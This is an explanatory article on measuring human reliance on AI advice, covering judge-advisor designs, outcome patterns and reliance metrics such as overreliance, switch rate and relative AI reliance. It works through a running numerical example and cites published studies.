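# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI by whether the AI was correct

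## Decisions with AI advice and their eight possible outcomes

Appropriate reliance on AI, in the common definition, means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The idea applies whenever a person decides with the help of a system that sometimes errs, as when a radiologist screens for breast cancer or a bank officer judges a loan application. Earlier research mostly looked for ways to make people accept such advice more often. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain that this goal is flawed because an AI that errs on some cases can mislead a physician who would have found the cancer without it, and a person who accepts all advice can never do better than the AI alone. Researchers therefore sort decisions by whether the AI was correct to learn which advice people accept.

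In these experiments, a person works through a series of items, each with an answer that the researchers know to be right. An AI gives advice on each item, but the person makes the final decision. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision on top of a base payment. The researchers knew which reviews were deceptive because crowd workers had written those for an earlier data set. Their classifier was right on 86% of reviews in general, but they chose 16 reviews on which it was right eight times and wrong eight times, so that they had plenty of both kinds of advice to study.

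Following Lee and See's 2004 work on automation, Schemmer and colleagues treat reliance as a behaviour. A person relies on advice by acting on it, so anyone who records the person's answers can observe reliance. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude towards the advisor. A bank customer may distrust an advisor and still decide that following the advice is the best option.

Most participants in these experiments are not professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance from behaviour, of which 20 recruited novices and seven used a simulated AI. The main studies of professionals are in medicine. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) draws on four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions.

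### The judge and the advisor

The setting comes from psychology, where *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced it as the judge-advisor system. According to Treffenstädt's *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017), the system was meant to fill a gap between research on groups of equals who decide together and research on individuals who decide alone. A patient who asks for medical advice fits neither case, since two people take part but only one decides. In the judge-advisor system, the judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, while one or more advisors offer opinions. On each problem, the judge usually forms an opinion, receives the advice, and then makes a final judgment.

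In many of the studies, Treffenstädt points out, judges saw only computer-generated numbers or advice reused from previous experiments. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), which covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, describes a similar laboratory session as typical. Participants answer quantitative questions, see an anonymous peer's opinion whether they want it or not, and revise their estimates, all within minutes. With a classifier in place of the peer, this is more or less a human-AI experiment.

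One thing did change on the way. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the judge moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A judge who estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km and settles on 430 km has moved 30% of the way toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it fully. Judges tend to move too little, which Treffenstädt counts among the most robust findings in the field. The formula doesn't include the true distance, so the weight is 0.3 whether the advice was right or badly wrong.

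According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies of AI advice multiplied around 2020 and typically use models that predict a label, such as "genuine" or "deceptive". A person either adopts the label or does not, and the resulting answer is right or wrong. The few language model studies the paper discusses kept this format by having people judge factual statements as true or false. A long chatbot reply that is partly accurate and partly mistaken would fit only after someone split it into separate claims.

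### One-stage and two-stage designs

In a one-stage (concurrent) design, the person sees the advice together with the item and gives only a final answer. In a two-stage (sequential) design, the person gives an initial answer before seeing any advice on the item, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. The two-stage design is the judge-advisor procedure with an AI as the advisor.

A recent example is *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and had to select the features the explanation highlighted as a check that they had read it. Finally, they predicted and rated their confidence again. In the conditions with several AIs, participants saw the pieces of advice one after another, each with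 its own check.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-stage design and four a one-stage design, so at least two used both. The two-stage design is probably less common in human-AI research overall, because the review included only studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require an initial answer.

An initial answer, collected before the person sees the AI's advice, helps show whether the advice changed the decision. Suppose a doctor reports no fracture on an X-ray that shows one, and the AI's advice was also "no fracture". A one-stage study records only a wrong final answer that matches wrong advice. The doctor may have seen the fracture and changed their mind because of the advice, or may have been going to miss it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters especially on ethical grounds, because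 only in the first case did the advice lead a competent person into a mistake. Agreement that would have existed without the advice is called overlap. Final answers alone cannot separate overlap from agreement that the advice produced, but adding an initial answer makes this possible, provided that having to answer first does not change how the person treats the advice.

### The eight outcomes

A one-stage study can sort its items into four groups, because the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong. A study that also records the initial answer can sort them into eight. In the table below, a doctor reads an X-ray of a broken wrist and must answer "fracture" or "no fracture".

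| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The doctor sees the fracture, the AI flags it too, and the doctor reports it. |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The doctor sees the fracture and the AI flags it, but the doctor has second thoughts and reports a healthy wrist. |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The doctor misses the fracture, looks again after the AI flags it, and reports it. |
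| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The doctor misses the fracture, takes the AI's flag for a false alarm, and reports a healthy wrist. |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The doctor sees the fracture, the AI's advice is "no fracture", and the doctor reports the fracture anyway. |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The doctor sees the fracture, the AI's advice is "no fracture", and the doctor drops the finding. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The doctor misses the fracture and so does the AI, but the doctor spots it on a last look. |
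| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The doctor misses the fracture, the AI misses it too, and the doctor reports a healthy wrist. |

A healthy wrist gives the same eight outcomes, with false alarms in place of missed fractures.

In four of the rows, the doctor and the AI initially disagree, and Schemmer and colleagues base their measures only on these. They call it correct AI reliance when the doctor accepts the AI's correct flag, and incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance, when the doctor dismisses it. When the AI's advice is wrong, a doctor who keeps a correct finding shows correct self-reliance, and one who drops it shows incorrect AI reliance, or over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four outcomes.

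Both papers leave out the rows where the AI confirms the doctor's initial answer. If the doctor's final answer is also the same, nobody can tell from the record whether the doctor relied on the AI or on their own reading. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word when the doctor's final answer contradicts both the initial answer and the AI's.

Other researchers keep all eight outcomes. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) calls them reliance patterns and applies them to four medical case studies, and Campagner and colleagues later built a larger set of measures on the same patterns. Keeping all eight has some merit, because confirmation could easily change a person's confidence, and Campagner and colleagues count such a change as a form of influence. A doctor who has missed a fracture, and then sees that the AI found nothing either, may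 feel surer of the mistake and less inclined to order another scan, even though the doctor's answer stays the same. Confidence ratings before and after the advice, like those in *More Isn't Always Better*, can detect some of these changes in confidence.

Inconsistent names for these outcomes make studies harder to compare. Raees and Papangelis review three naming schemes, and the same word can describe a good outcome in one and a bad outcome in another. When a doctor misses a fracture and then rightly accepts the AI's flag, Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance", but Cabitza and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance". The older convention considers only the advice and the final answer, so it counts over-reliance when the doctor and the AI both miss the fracture and the doctor's final answer is still wrong, an outcome that Schemmer and colleagues don't name.

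Campagner and colleagues also list a bias that may explain each pattern, such as automation bias when a person abandons a right answer for wrong advice, and algorithmic aversion when a person rightly overrules the AI. These are better read as suggestions, since the doctor who overrules the AI may have seen the broken bone rather than been averse to algorithms. Describing an outcome by its three parts avoids both problems.

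The table is this simple because the doctor has only two options, so the doctor and the AI must agree whenever both are wrong. With three or more options, they can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose the wrist is broken, the doctor first answers "sprain", the AI advises "dislocation", and the doctor changes to "dislocation". This would be recorded as wrong, wrong, wrong, the same as if the AI had agreed with the doctor and the doctor had kept the first answer. A study with more than two options therefore has to record which answer the person gave at each step as well as whether it was right.

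### A running example

An invented example helps explain the measures that researchers have built on these outcomes. One person answers 100 two-option items in a two-stage design. The person's initial answer and the AI's advice are both right on 45 items. Only the AI is right on 25, only the person on 15, and neither on the remaining 15. The person keeps every answer that the AI confirms, but switches to the AI's answer on 10 of the 25 items where only the AI was right and on 6 of the 15 where only the person was right.

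| Initial answer and advice | Items | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Neither right | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| All items | 100 | 64 | 36 |

The last two columns of the first four rows show the eight outcomes. Two are empty because this person never abandons an answer that the AI has confirmed. Alone, the person is right on 45 + 15 = 60 items (60%), and the AI is right on 45 + 25 = 70 (70%). The person's final answers are right on 45 + 10 + 9 = 64 items (64%). With the advice, the person corrects ten mistakes and makes six new ones, so their accuracy is four points higher than without the AI and six points lower than if they had copied it every time.

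## Agreement with the AI when it is right and when it is wrong

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's advice. A researcher can compute it without knowing the person's initial answer or the right answer. In the running example, the final answer matches the advice on the 60 items where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and on the 16 where the person switched to the AI's answer. The agreement rate is therefore 76%.

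That figure is hard to interpret alone. With the same AI, one person could reach 76% by following all 70 pieces of correct advice and six of the 30 wrong ones, and would be right on 94 items. Another could reach 76% by following all 30 pieces of wrong advice and 46 of the correct ones, and would be right on only 46 items.

### Splitting agreement by the AI's correctness

Researchers who want to tell these two people apart look at correct and wrong advice separately. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which concerns people who search for information with chatbots, gives the usual definitions: overreliance means accepting incorrect AI predictions, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. As rates, they are

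overreliance rate = final answers that match wrong advice / items with wrong advice

underreliance rate = final answers that do not match correct advice / items with correct advice

Even a one-stage study can supply the numbers, because both rates use only the advice, the final answer and the answer key.

| Advice | Items | Final answer matches the advice | Final answer does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
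| Correct | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Wrong | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| All | 100 | 76 | 24 |

In the running example, the overreliance rate is 21/30 = 70% and the underreliance rate is 15/70 = 21%.

A 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues provided an influential early case for the split. It tested whether an AI's explanations help people work with it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that the explanations made people accept the AI's recommendations more often, whether these were right or wrong. The teams were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. A researcher who looked only at the higher agreement rate might have called the explanations a success. Splitting that rate by whether the AI was correct shows that underreliance fell and overreliance rose.

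On two-option items, the overreliance rate is the error rate when the advice is wrong, and the underreliance rate is the error rate when the advice is correct. The person with a 70% overreliance rate therefore has an accuracy of 30% on wrong-advice items, and the 21% underreliance rate means an accuracy of 79% on correct-advice items. Weighting the two accuracies by their shares of the items (0.7 × 79% + 0.3 × 30%) gives the overall accuracy of 64%. If a two-option study reports both less overreliance and better accuracy on wrong-advice items, these are the same finding.

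With three or more answer options, the error rate still measures underreliance when the AI is right, but it is only an upper limit on overreliance when the AI is wrong. If a wrist is broken and the AI suggests "dislocation", a doctor who answers "sprain" has made a mistake without following the AI.

Both rates also assume that the AI gives advice that a person's answer can match. But a chatbot may offer arguments for two options without recommending either, or a person may accept its argument but reject its conclusion. For such cases, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests other measures, such as how much a person's text changes between the draft and the final version, or whether the person achieved their goal.

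### One word, several denominators

Researchers who report a rate of "over-reliance" do not always use the same denominator. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without advice from a classifier that was right on 35 of the images. They report over-reliance of 15.6%, as a share of all decisions. Because the classifier was wrong on only 30% of the images, this figure could not have exceeded 30%. As a share of the decisions with wrong advice, over-reliance was 52%.

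Other studies, including those by Schemmer and colleagues and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, count only the right answers that a person gives up for wrong advice. In the running example, the person does this on six of the 15 items where only they were initially right, or 40%.

Raees and Papangelis use "overreliance" in two ways in one review. In their overview of the older convention, it covers every final answer that matches wrong advice. Their formula counts only right answers that the person abandoned, and divides that count by the number of items on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, whichever was right. In the running example, this gives 6/40 = 15%.

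*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) may use a fifth version. It studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament. On some questions, a team agreed on an initial answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with their confidence and explanations, and then chose a final answer. The paper reports over-reliance as 1.7% of the times that the humans were initially correct. Taken literally, that denominator includes the many times when the AIs confirmed the team's answer. The person in the running example was initially correct on 60 items, so their over-reliance would be 6/60 = 10%.

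| Numerator | Denominator | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match wrong advice | All items | 21/100 = 21% |
| Final answers that match wrong advice | Items with wrong advice | 21/30 = 70% |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | Items where only the person was initially right | 6/15 = 40% |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | Items where person and AI initially disagreed | 6/40 = 15% |
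| Right answers given up for wrong advice | Items where the person was initially right | 6/60 = 10% |

One person's record can therefore give a rate anywhere from 10% to 70%. The quiz players' 1.7% and the students' 15.6% are not on the same scale. The quiz players' rate rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, so their average is low largely because it includes occasions when nothing could have misled them.

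Dividing by all items is useful for measuring outcomes. If the 100 items were patients, a hospital would want to know that 21 left with a wrong diagnosis that matched the AI's. But this rate is a poor measure of how someone treats advice, because it falls when the AI makes fewer errors, even if the person's behavior stays the same. Dividing by all initial disagreements has a similar weakness, because the AI was right in 25 of those 40 items and the person had no chance to over-rely on it there. Dividing by the items with wrong advice, or by those where only the person was initially right, avoids this problem. The first of these two rates measures final agreement with the AI, while the second measures switching to its answer.

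All five also depend on the answer key. Baltay and colleagues first scored the students against the labels of the public database that supplied the X-rays. They then had a radiologist and two radiology residents regrade the images, and this panel placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, over-reliance made up 11.4% of all decisions under the database labels and 7.8% under the panel's. As a share of decisions made with wrong advice, it fell from 44% to 35%, although the students' answers were the same. The panel's labels made the classifier's advice correct on three images where it had been counted as wrong, and wrong on two where it had been counted as correct. The panel members often disagreed with one another, so their key may not be the better one.

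### Which measures researchers report

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report overreliance, eight report underreliance and eight report the agreement rate. Ten report relative AI reliance, which covers only items where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Only two studies report both overreliance and relative AI reliance, so results are difficult to compare between studies that use one measure and studies that use the other. The counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

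Eight studies measured both overreliance and underreliance, five measured only overreliance, and none measured only underreliance. A warning that makes people distrust all advice will lower the overreliance rate, but without the underreliance rate, nobody would see that people were also rejecting more correct advice. *The Decision to Verify* describes underreliance as understudied and potentially just as harmful as overreliance.

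### Agreement that existed before the advice

The person in the running example agreed with 79% of the correct advice and 70% of the wrong advice, but this difference doesn't show that they could tell the two apart. When the advice contradicted their initial answer, they adopted it 40% of the time whether it was correct (10 of 25) or wrong (6 of 15).

The whole gap comes from what the person already knew. Before any advice appeared, the person's answers matched 45 of the 70 correct pieces of advice (64.3%) and 15 of the 30 wrong ones (50%). This is the overlap. For someone who keeps every answer that the AI confirms,

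agreement = overlap + (1 − overlap) × share of contrary advice adopted

If people adopt the AI's advice in 40% of the cases where they initially disagree, regardless of whether it is correct, agreement with correct advice rises from 64.3% to 78.6% (64.3% + 35.7% × 0.4). Agreement with wrong advice rises from 50% to 70% (50% + 50% × 0.4). Adopting advice indiscriminately therefore narrows the gap between the two from about 14 points to just under nine.

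Suppose the same person had ignored the AI altogether. Their final answers would be their initial ones, and half of those were wrong on the items where the AI's advice was wrong. Their overreliance rate would be 50%, even though they never relied on the AI. Their underreliance rate would be 25/70 = 36%, which sounds right for someone who ignores advice, but most of their agreement with correct advice would also be coincidence.

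The knee X-ray study suggests that overlap can be very large in practice. The students made 2,550 decisions with advice, and their final diagnosis matched wrong advice in about 398. Yet across all decisions, they changed only 59 diagnoses from right to wrong after seeing the classifier's advice. So in at least 85% of the cases that Baltay and colleagues count as over-reliance, the student had already made the same mistake alone. Assuming the students hardly ever abandoned a diagnosis that the classifier confirmed, they gave up only about 14% of their right answers when it contradicted them. They also corrected 184 wrong diagnoses. Overall, the students look much less gullible than an over-reliance rate of 52% suggests.

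For this reason, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* treats agreement as only an approximation of reliance. If researchers have people's initial answers, they can instead compute the switch rate, which leaves out items where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Otherwise, they can compare people who get advice with a control group that gets none.

### A comparison with unassisted people

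In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison and split the results by whether the AI was correct. They studied whether people and AI can do better together than either does alone, using questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception by an AI assistant. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

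Xu and colleagues recruited 420 people to answer questions without AI assistance and a separate group of 46 to answer with it. The assisted group saw the two answers that the model considered most likely, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. The researchers compared the groups on 122 of the questions where the model was least confident, using three answers per question from each group. The model's own answer, the most common one in 20 attempts, was right on 46 of these questions and wrong on 76.

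| Model's own answer | Questions | Accuracy without assistance | Accuracy with assistance | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

The column without assistance again shows overlap, or at least shared difficulty. People who had not seen the model's answers were more than twice as accurate on the questions it got right as on those it got wrong. If Xu and colleagues had tested only the assisted group, they would have found a 36-point gap between the two kinds of questions, but 24 of those points were not due to the assistance.

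Xu and colleagues take the difference between the two gains as a sign of overreliance, because the assistance clearly helped where the model was right and not where it was wrong. But they did not test that difference, and the fact that one gain is statistically significant and the other is not doesn't establish that the two differ. The difference is 12.1 points, with a rough 95% interval from −2 to 26 if the two gains are independent. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the published intervals are about as wide as they would be if every answer were independent, whereas each question received three answers and each person gave several.

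The assisted group was also slightly more accurate than the unassisted group on the questions the model got wrong. It should have been less accurate there if the suggestions had mostly led people to abandon right answers. Some people may still have been misled, but offset in the average by others who were helped.

Xu and colleagues have more direct evidence from the answers themselves. The assisted group adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The 61% is not an overreliance rate, because 22% of the suggestions adopted on these questions were right. Each person saw two suggestions generated in a separate request to the model, so one could be right even when the model's usual answer was wrong. Adopted wrong suggestions made up about 48% of the group's answers on these questions, while the group's total error rate was 75%. Because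 there were more than two options, using the error rate to measure overreliance would have overstated it by a wide margin. Some of the 48% must again be overlap, which can't be separated out because nobody in the assisted group gave an initial answer.

The unassisted group is also an imperfect baseline, because its members could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively. Some may therefore have had AI advice, which would make the measured effect of the suggestions smaller or larger, depending on how good that advice was.

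Xu and colleagues also examined individual questions in the larger set of 191 from which the 122 came. On 15 of them, neither suggestion was right, and most of the assisted group answered wrongly while most of the unassisted group answered correctly. More than half of the 15 were factual questions that people could look up online. Xu and colleagues suspect that on tedious questions a ready answer tempts people to skip checking. That is plausible, but each majority was only a handful of people, so on some of the 15 questions the two groups could have differed by chance.

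## Switching after an initial disagreement

A two-stage trial collects the initial answer that the study by Xu and colleagues lacked. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran such trials in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, using predictions about speed dating. Each subject read about a real speed dater and their date, including how the speed dater had rated the date, and predicted whether the speed dater would want to meet that person again. The subject then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could revise their own. Each subject did this for 40 events.

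Recording initial answers makes it possible to exclude subjects who already agreed with the model, but it doesn't prove that the advice caused the others to switch. Some subjects who first predicted "no", then saw the model's "yes" and changed their answer to "yes", might have done so anyway after a second look at the profile.

### The switch rate and accuracy after disagreement

Once researchers have initial answers, they can compute two rates on the initial disagreements:

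switch rate = initial disagreements where the person adopts the AI's answer / all initial disagreements

accuracy after initial disagreement = initial disagreements where the final answer is right / all initial disagreements

In the running example, the person and the AI initially disagree on 40 items. The person switches on 10 of the 25 items where the AI is right and on 6 of the 15 where it is wrong, so the switch rate is 16/40 = 40%. The final answer is right on the 10 items where the person switches to a correct answer and on the 9 where the person keeps one, so accuracy after initial disagreement is 19/40 = 47.5%. The agreement rate of 76% is much higher than the switch rate because 60 of the 76 matches existed before the advice.

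Yin and colleagues reported both the agreement rate and the switch rate, which they called the agreement fraction and switch fraction. They told some of their 1,994 subjects nothing about the model's accuracy, and told others that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% in earlier tests. All subjects saw the same predictions. Before they had any feedback, subjects who had been told 90% or 95% followed the model more often. The stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switch rates, but only 3.6% of the variation in agreement rates. The smaller effect on agreement is to be expected, because a statement about accuracy can hardly change answers that already match the model's. If a person and a model initially agree on 60% of items, a ten-point rise in the switch rate raises the agreement rate by only four points.

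Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, call the switch rate a stricter measure of trust than agreement, and they built their trial around it. They asked 72 crowd workers to predict from census profiles whether people earned more than $50,000. After making an initial prediction, participants chose between their own prediction and the model's. When the two matched, the program recorded that answer as final without asking them to choose.

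Half of the participants had to decide whether to hand the item over to the model without seeing its prediction. Because these participants could not know whether they disagreed with the model, Zhang and colleagues calculated their switch percentage over all trials. The two groups' switch percentages did not differ significantly, but the comparison shows little because the percentages measure different things.

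Participants switched more often when they could see how confident the model was, mainly on items where its confidence was above 80%, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people seldom disagreed with the model when it was confident, so the extra switching affected few items. They also suggest that when the model was unsure, people's own answers were no better than the model's. This explanation seems reasonable, but with only 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

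As with overreliance, the same name can refer to measures with different denominators. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) defines the switching rate as the probability, over all items, that AI assistance changes a person's decision. By this definition, the person in the running example would have a switching rate of 16/100 = 16% instead of 40%.

### Similar switching, different results

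Someone with a 40% switch rate could be using advice very well or very badly. Two other people could face the same 40 disagreements and also switch 16 times. One might switch only where the AI is right and keep all 15 of their own right answers, ending up right on 31 of the 40 items. The other might switch on all 15 items where the AI is wrong and on only one where it is right, ending up right on one.

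He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) provide a milder example from real data in *Knowing About Knowing*. They gave 249 people two batches of six logic questions, each with four options. In each batch, the AI's advice was right on four questions and wrong on two. Overall, people switched in 45% of initial disagreements. After each batch, they guessed how many of their final answers were right. In the first batch, people who guessed correctly had an average switch rate of 53%, close to the 50% for people who guessed too low. But accuracy after initial disagreement was 53% for the first group and 65% for the second.

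This doesn't establish that modest people handle advice better. He and colleagues sorted people by comparing their guess with their actual score on the same six questions, so anyone who got lucky on those questions was more likely to be classed as an underestimator. The same problem affects their finding about a tutorial that showed people their mistakes. Among underestimators who took it, accuracy after initial disagreement fell from 68% to 44% between batches, but the switch rate didn't reflect this, rising only from 47% to 48%. He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial made these people feel superior to the AI. However, a group selected partly for a lucky first batch would tend to do worse in the next one even without a tutorial, and the overestimators, selected partly for bad luck, did improve.

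The obvious remedy is to compute the switch rate separately for right and wrong advice. In the running example, both rates are 40%. On two-option items, the switch rate for right advice is relative AI reliance, and the switch rate for wrong advice is one minus relative self-reliance.

Accuracy after initial disagreement takes correctness into account, but it reflects both the person's judgment and the AI's. Someone who always switched would be right on 25 of the 40 items (62.5%), and someone who never switched would be right on 15 (37.5%). If the person in the running example had chosen 16 items to switch on at random, they would have made 10 good switches and 6 bad ones on average, the same as their actual result. They could raise their score from 47.5% to 62.5% by switching every time, without judging any of the AI's advice.

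Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight report the switch rate and five report accuracy after initial disagreement.

### When the answer is a number

For numerical answers, the weight of advice corresponds to the switch rate, except that people can move part of the way towards the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards those described neutrally, and 48% towards those whose description suggested good advice.

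The formula can give weights below 0 or above 1. Suppose the judge from earlier, who estimated 400 km and heard 500 km from the advisor, settles on 520 km. The final estimate overshoots the advice, and the weight is (520 − 400)/(500 − 400) = 1.2. A final estimate of 380 km moves away from the advice and gives −0.2. The weight is also unstable when the advice is close to the initial estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns. If the advice had been 402 km and the judge settled on 410 km, the weight would be 10/2 = 5, although the judge moved only 10 km.

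Researchers therefore trim the values, though not always in the same way. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* sets every weight above 1 to 1, a common practice. Its formula also uses absolute distances, so the judge who moves away from the advice to 380 km would get the same 0.2 as one who moves toward it to 420 km. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, keeps negative weights and treats them as a sign of distrust.

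If the advice equals the initial estimate, the formula divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded the 2.33% of answers where this happened, because it was unclear whether the participant was following the advice or keeping their own estimate.

With two categories, this rare problem affects a large share of the data. If "genuine" is coded as 0 and "deceptive" as 1, and a person first answers "genuine" but the AI advises "deceptive", the weight of advice is (final answer − 0)/(1 − 0), which is 1 if the person switches and 0 if not. When the advice matches the initial answer, the denominator is zero and the item drops out. The average weight over the remaining items is therefore the switch rate. In the running example, that is 16 switches out of 40 items, or 0.4.

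An average weight of 0.4 for numerical answers is more ambiguous, because everyone might have moved 40% of the way, or 40% of people might have adopted the advice completely while the rest ignored it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, measured whether people moved separately from how far they moved. Their participants answered two-option questions on a slider that ran from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other, so answers could shift by degrees. Participants saw identical advice labelled as coming from an AI or from people. For dating paintings, 52% of responses changed after "AI" advice and 46% after "human" advice. For spotting sarcasm, the figures were 34% and 40%. But among responses that did change, the researchers found no significant difference in how far people moved, so the label seemed to affect only whether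 people used the advice.

### Confirmed answers and third options

The switch rate excludes items where the AI confirms the initial answer, but a slider can still record a change in certainty on them. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people revised less often when the advice favoured the side they had already chosen, partly because those near the end of the slider had little room to move further. Confirming advice still tended to shift answers towards greater certainty, compared with contradicting advice.

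Questions with more than two options cause a different problem, because a person given contrary advice can switch to a third answer. Suppose the right answer to a logic question in *Knowing About Knowing* is A, but the person first chooses B and the AI suggests C.

| Final answer | Counts as a switch | Counts as right | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (own answer) | No | No | The person ignored the advice or considered it and rejected it. |
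| C (AI's answer) | Yes | No | The person exchanged one mistake for another. |
| A (right answer) | No | Yes | The AI's odd suggestion made the person think again. |
| D (another wrong answer) | No | No | The person lost faith in B without accepting C. |

The switch rate counts only switches to the AI's answer, so it groups people who reconsider and find the right answer in a third option with people who keep their initial answer. The 55% of disagreements in which He and colleagues' participants did not switch can therefore include cases where participants abandoned their initial answer. Reporting moves to a third option separately would solve this.

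Splitting the switch rate by the AI's correctness is also less informative when there are more than two options. With two options, switching to wrong advice always means giving up a right answer, but with four it may mean moving from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't change accuracy. To count harmful switches, a researcher must also know whether the initial answer was right. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance exclude items where the initial answer and the advice were both wrong, while accuracy after initial disagreement includes them.

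### Advice from several AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* extends the two-stage trial to panels of AIs. In its main experiment, 260 participants each made 50 predictions about people's income, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted a second date. They received advice from one, three or five AIs. The AIs were simple decision trees, and the researchers selected trees that were each right on exactly 35 of the 50 items, so that all were equally accurate. Since the AIs on a panel could disagree, the researchers counted a switch when a participant moved to the majority's answer.

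Larger panels did not significantly change the switch rate. For income, it was 54% with one AI, 64% with three and 60% with five. In the reoffending task, the agreement rate rose from 80% with one AI to 85% with five, but the researchers did not take this as greater reliance because no other measure rose significantly. The average agreement and switch rates suggest the researchers were at least partly right. Based on those averages, initial answers already matched the advice on roughly 70% of items with one AI and 75% with five, so this initial match probably accounts for over half of the increase in agreement.

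Whether the panel was unanimous mattered much more. The table shows the switch rate for panels of three, split by whether the majority was right.

| Task | Panel | Switch rate | Majority right | Majority wrong | Accuracy after initial disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 84% | 90% | 79% | 57% |
| Income | Split | 44% | 46% | 40% | 51% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 56% | 54% | 58% | 53% |
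| Reoffending | Split | 28% | 31% | 25% | 47% |
| Second date | Unanimous | 63% | 59% | 68% | 57% |
| Second date | Split | 35% | 37% | 35% | 48% |

Participants switched far more often when all three AIs disagreed with them, but the increase was about as large when the advice was wrong as when it was right. In the income task, the switch rate rose by 44 points when the majority was right and by 39 points when it was wrong. Accuracy after initial disagreement rose by only six points in that task, and the increase was not statistically significant in the other two.

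The figures for panels that were unanimous but wrong are uncertain. They vary widely between participants, probably because many people saw only one or two such items. The researchers also did not assign unanimity at random. Panels were unanimous on items where the trees happened to agree, and these items may differ in other ways, such as having profiles that make the AIs' explanations more convincing.

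With five AIs, the switch rate in the income task fell from 88% for unanimous panels to 74% when one AI dissented and 30% when two did. The 30% rate is hard to compare with a switch rate for a single AI, because participants who keep their initial answer against a majority of three still have two AIs that agree with them, and may be relying on those two.

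## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

When a person switches to the AI's answer, the switch can correct a mistake or cause one. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, proposed a separate rate for each case, and largely the same researchers gave the rates their present form in the 2023 paper on hotel reviews:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = items where the person was initially wrong, the AI was right and the final answer is right / items where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right

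relative self-reliance (RSR) = items where the person was initially right, the AI was wrong and the final answer is right / items where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong

In the running example, RAIR = 10/25 = 0.40 and RSR = 9/15 = 0.60. Someone who switched at every disagreement would have an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switched would have the reverse. A high score on one rate is therefore weak evidence of appropriate reliance on its own.

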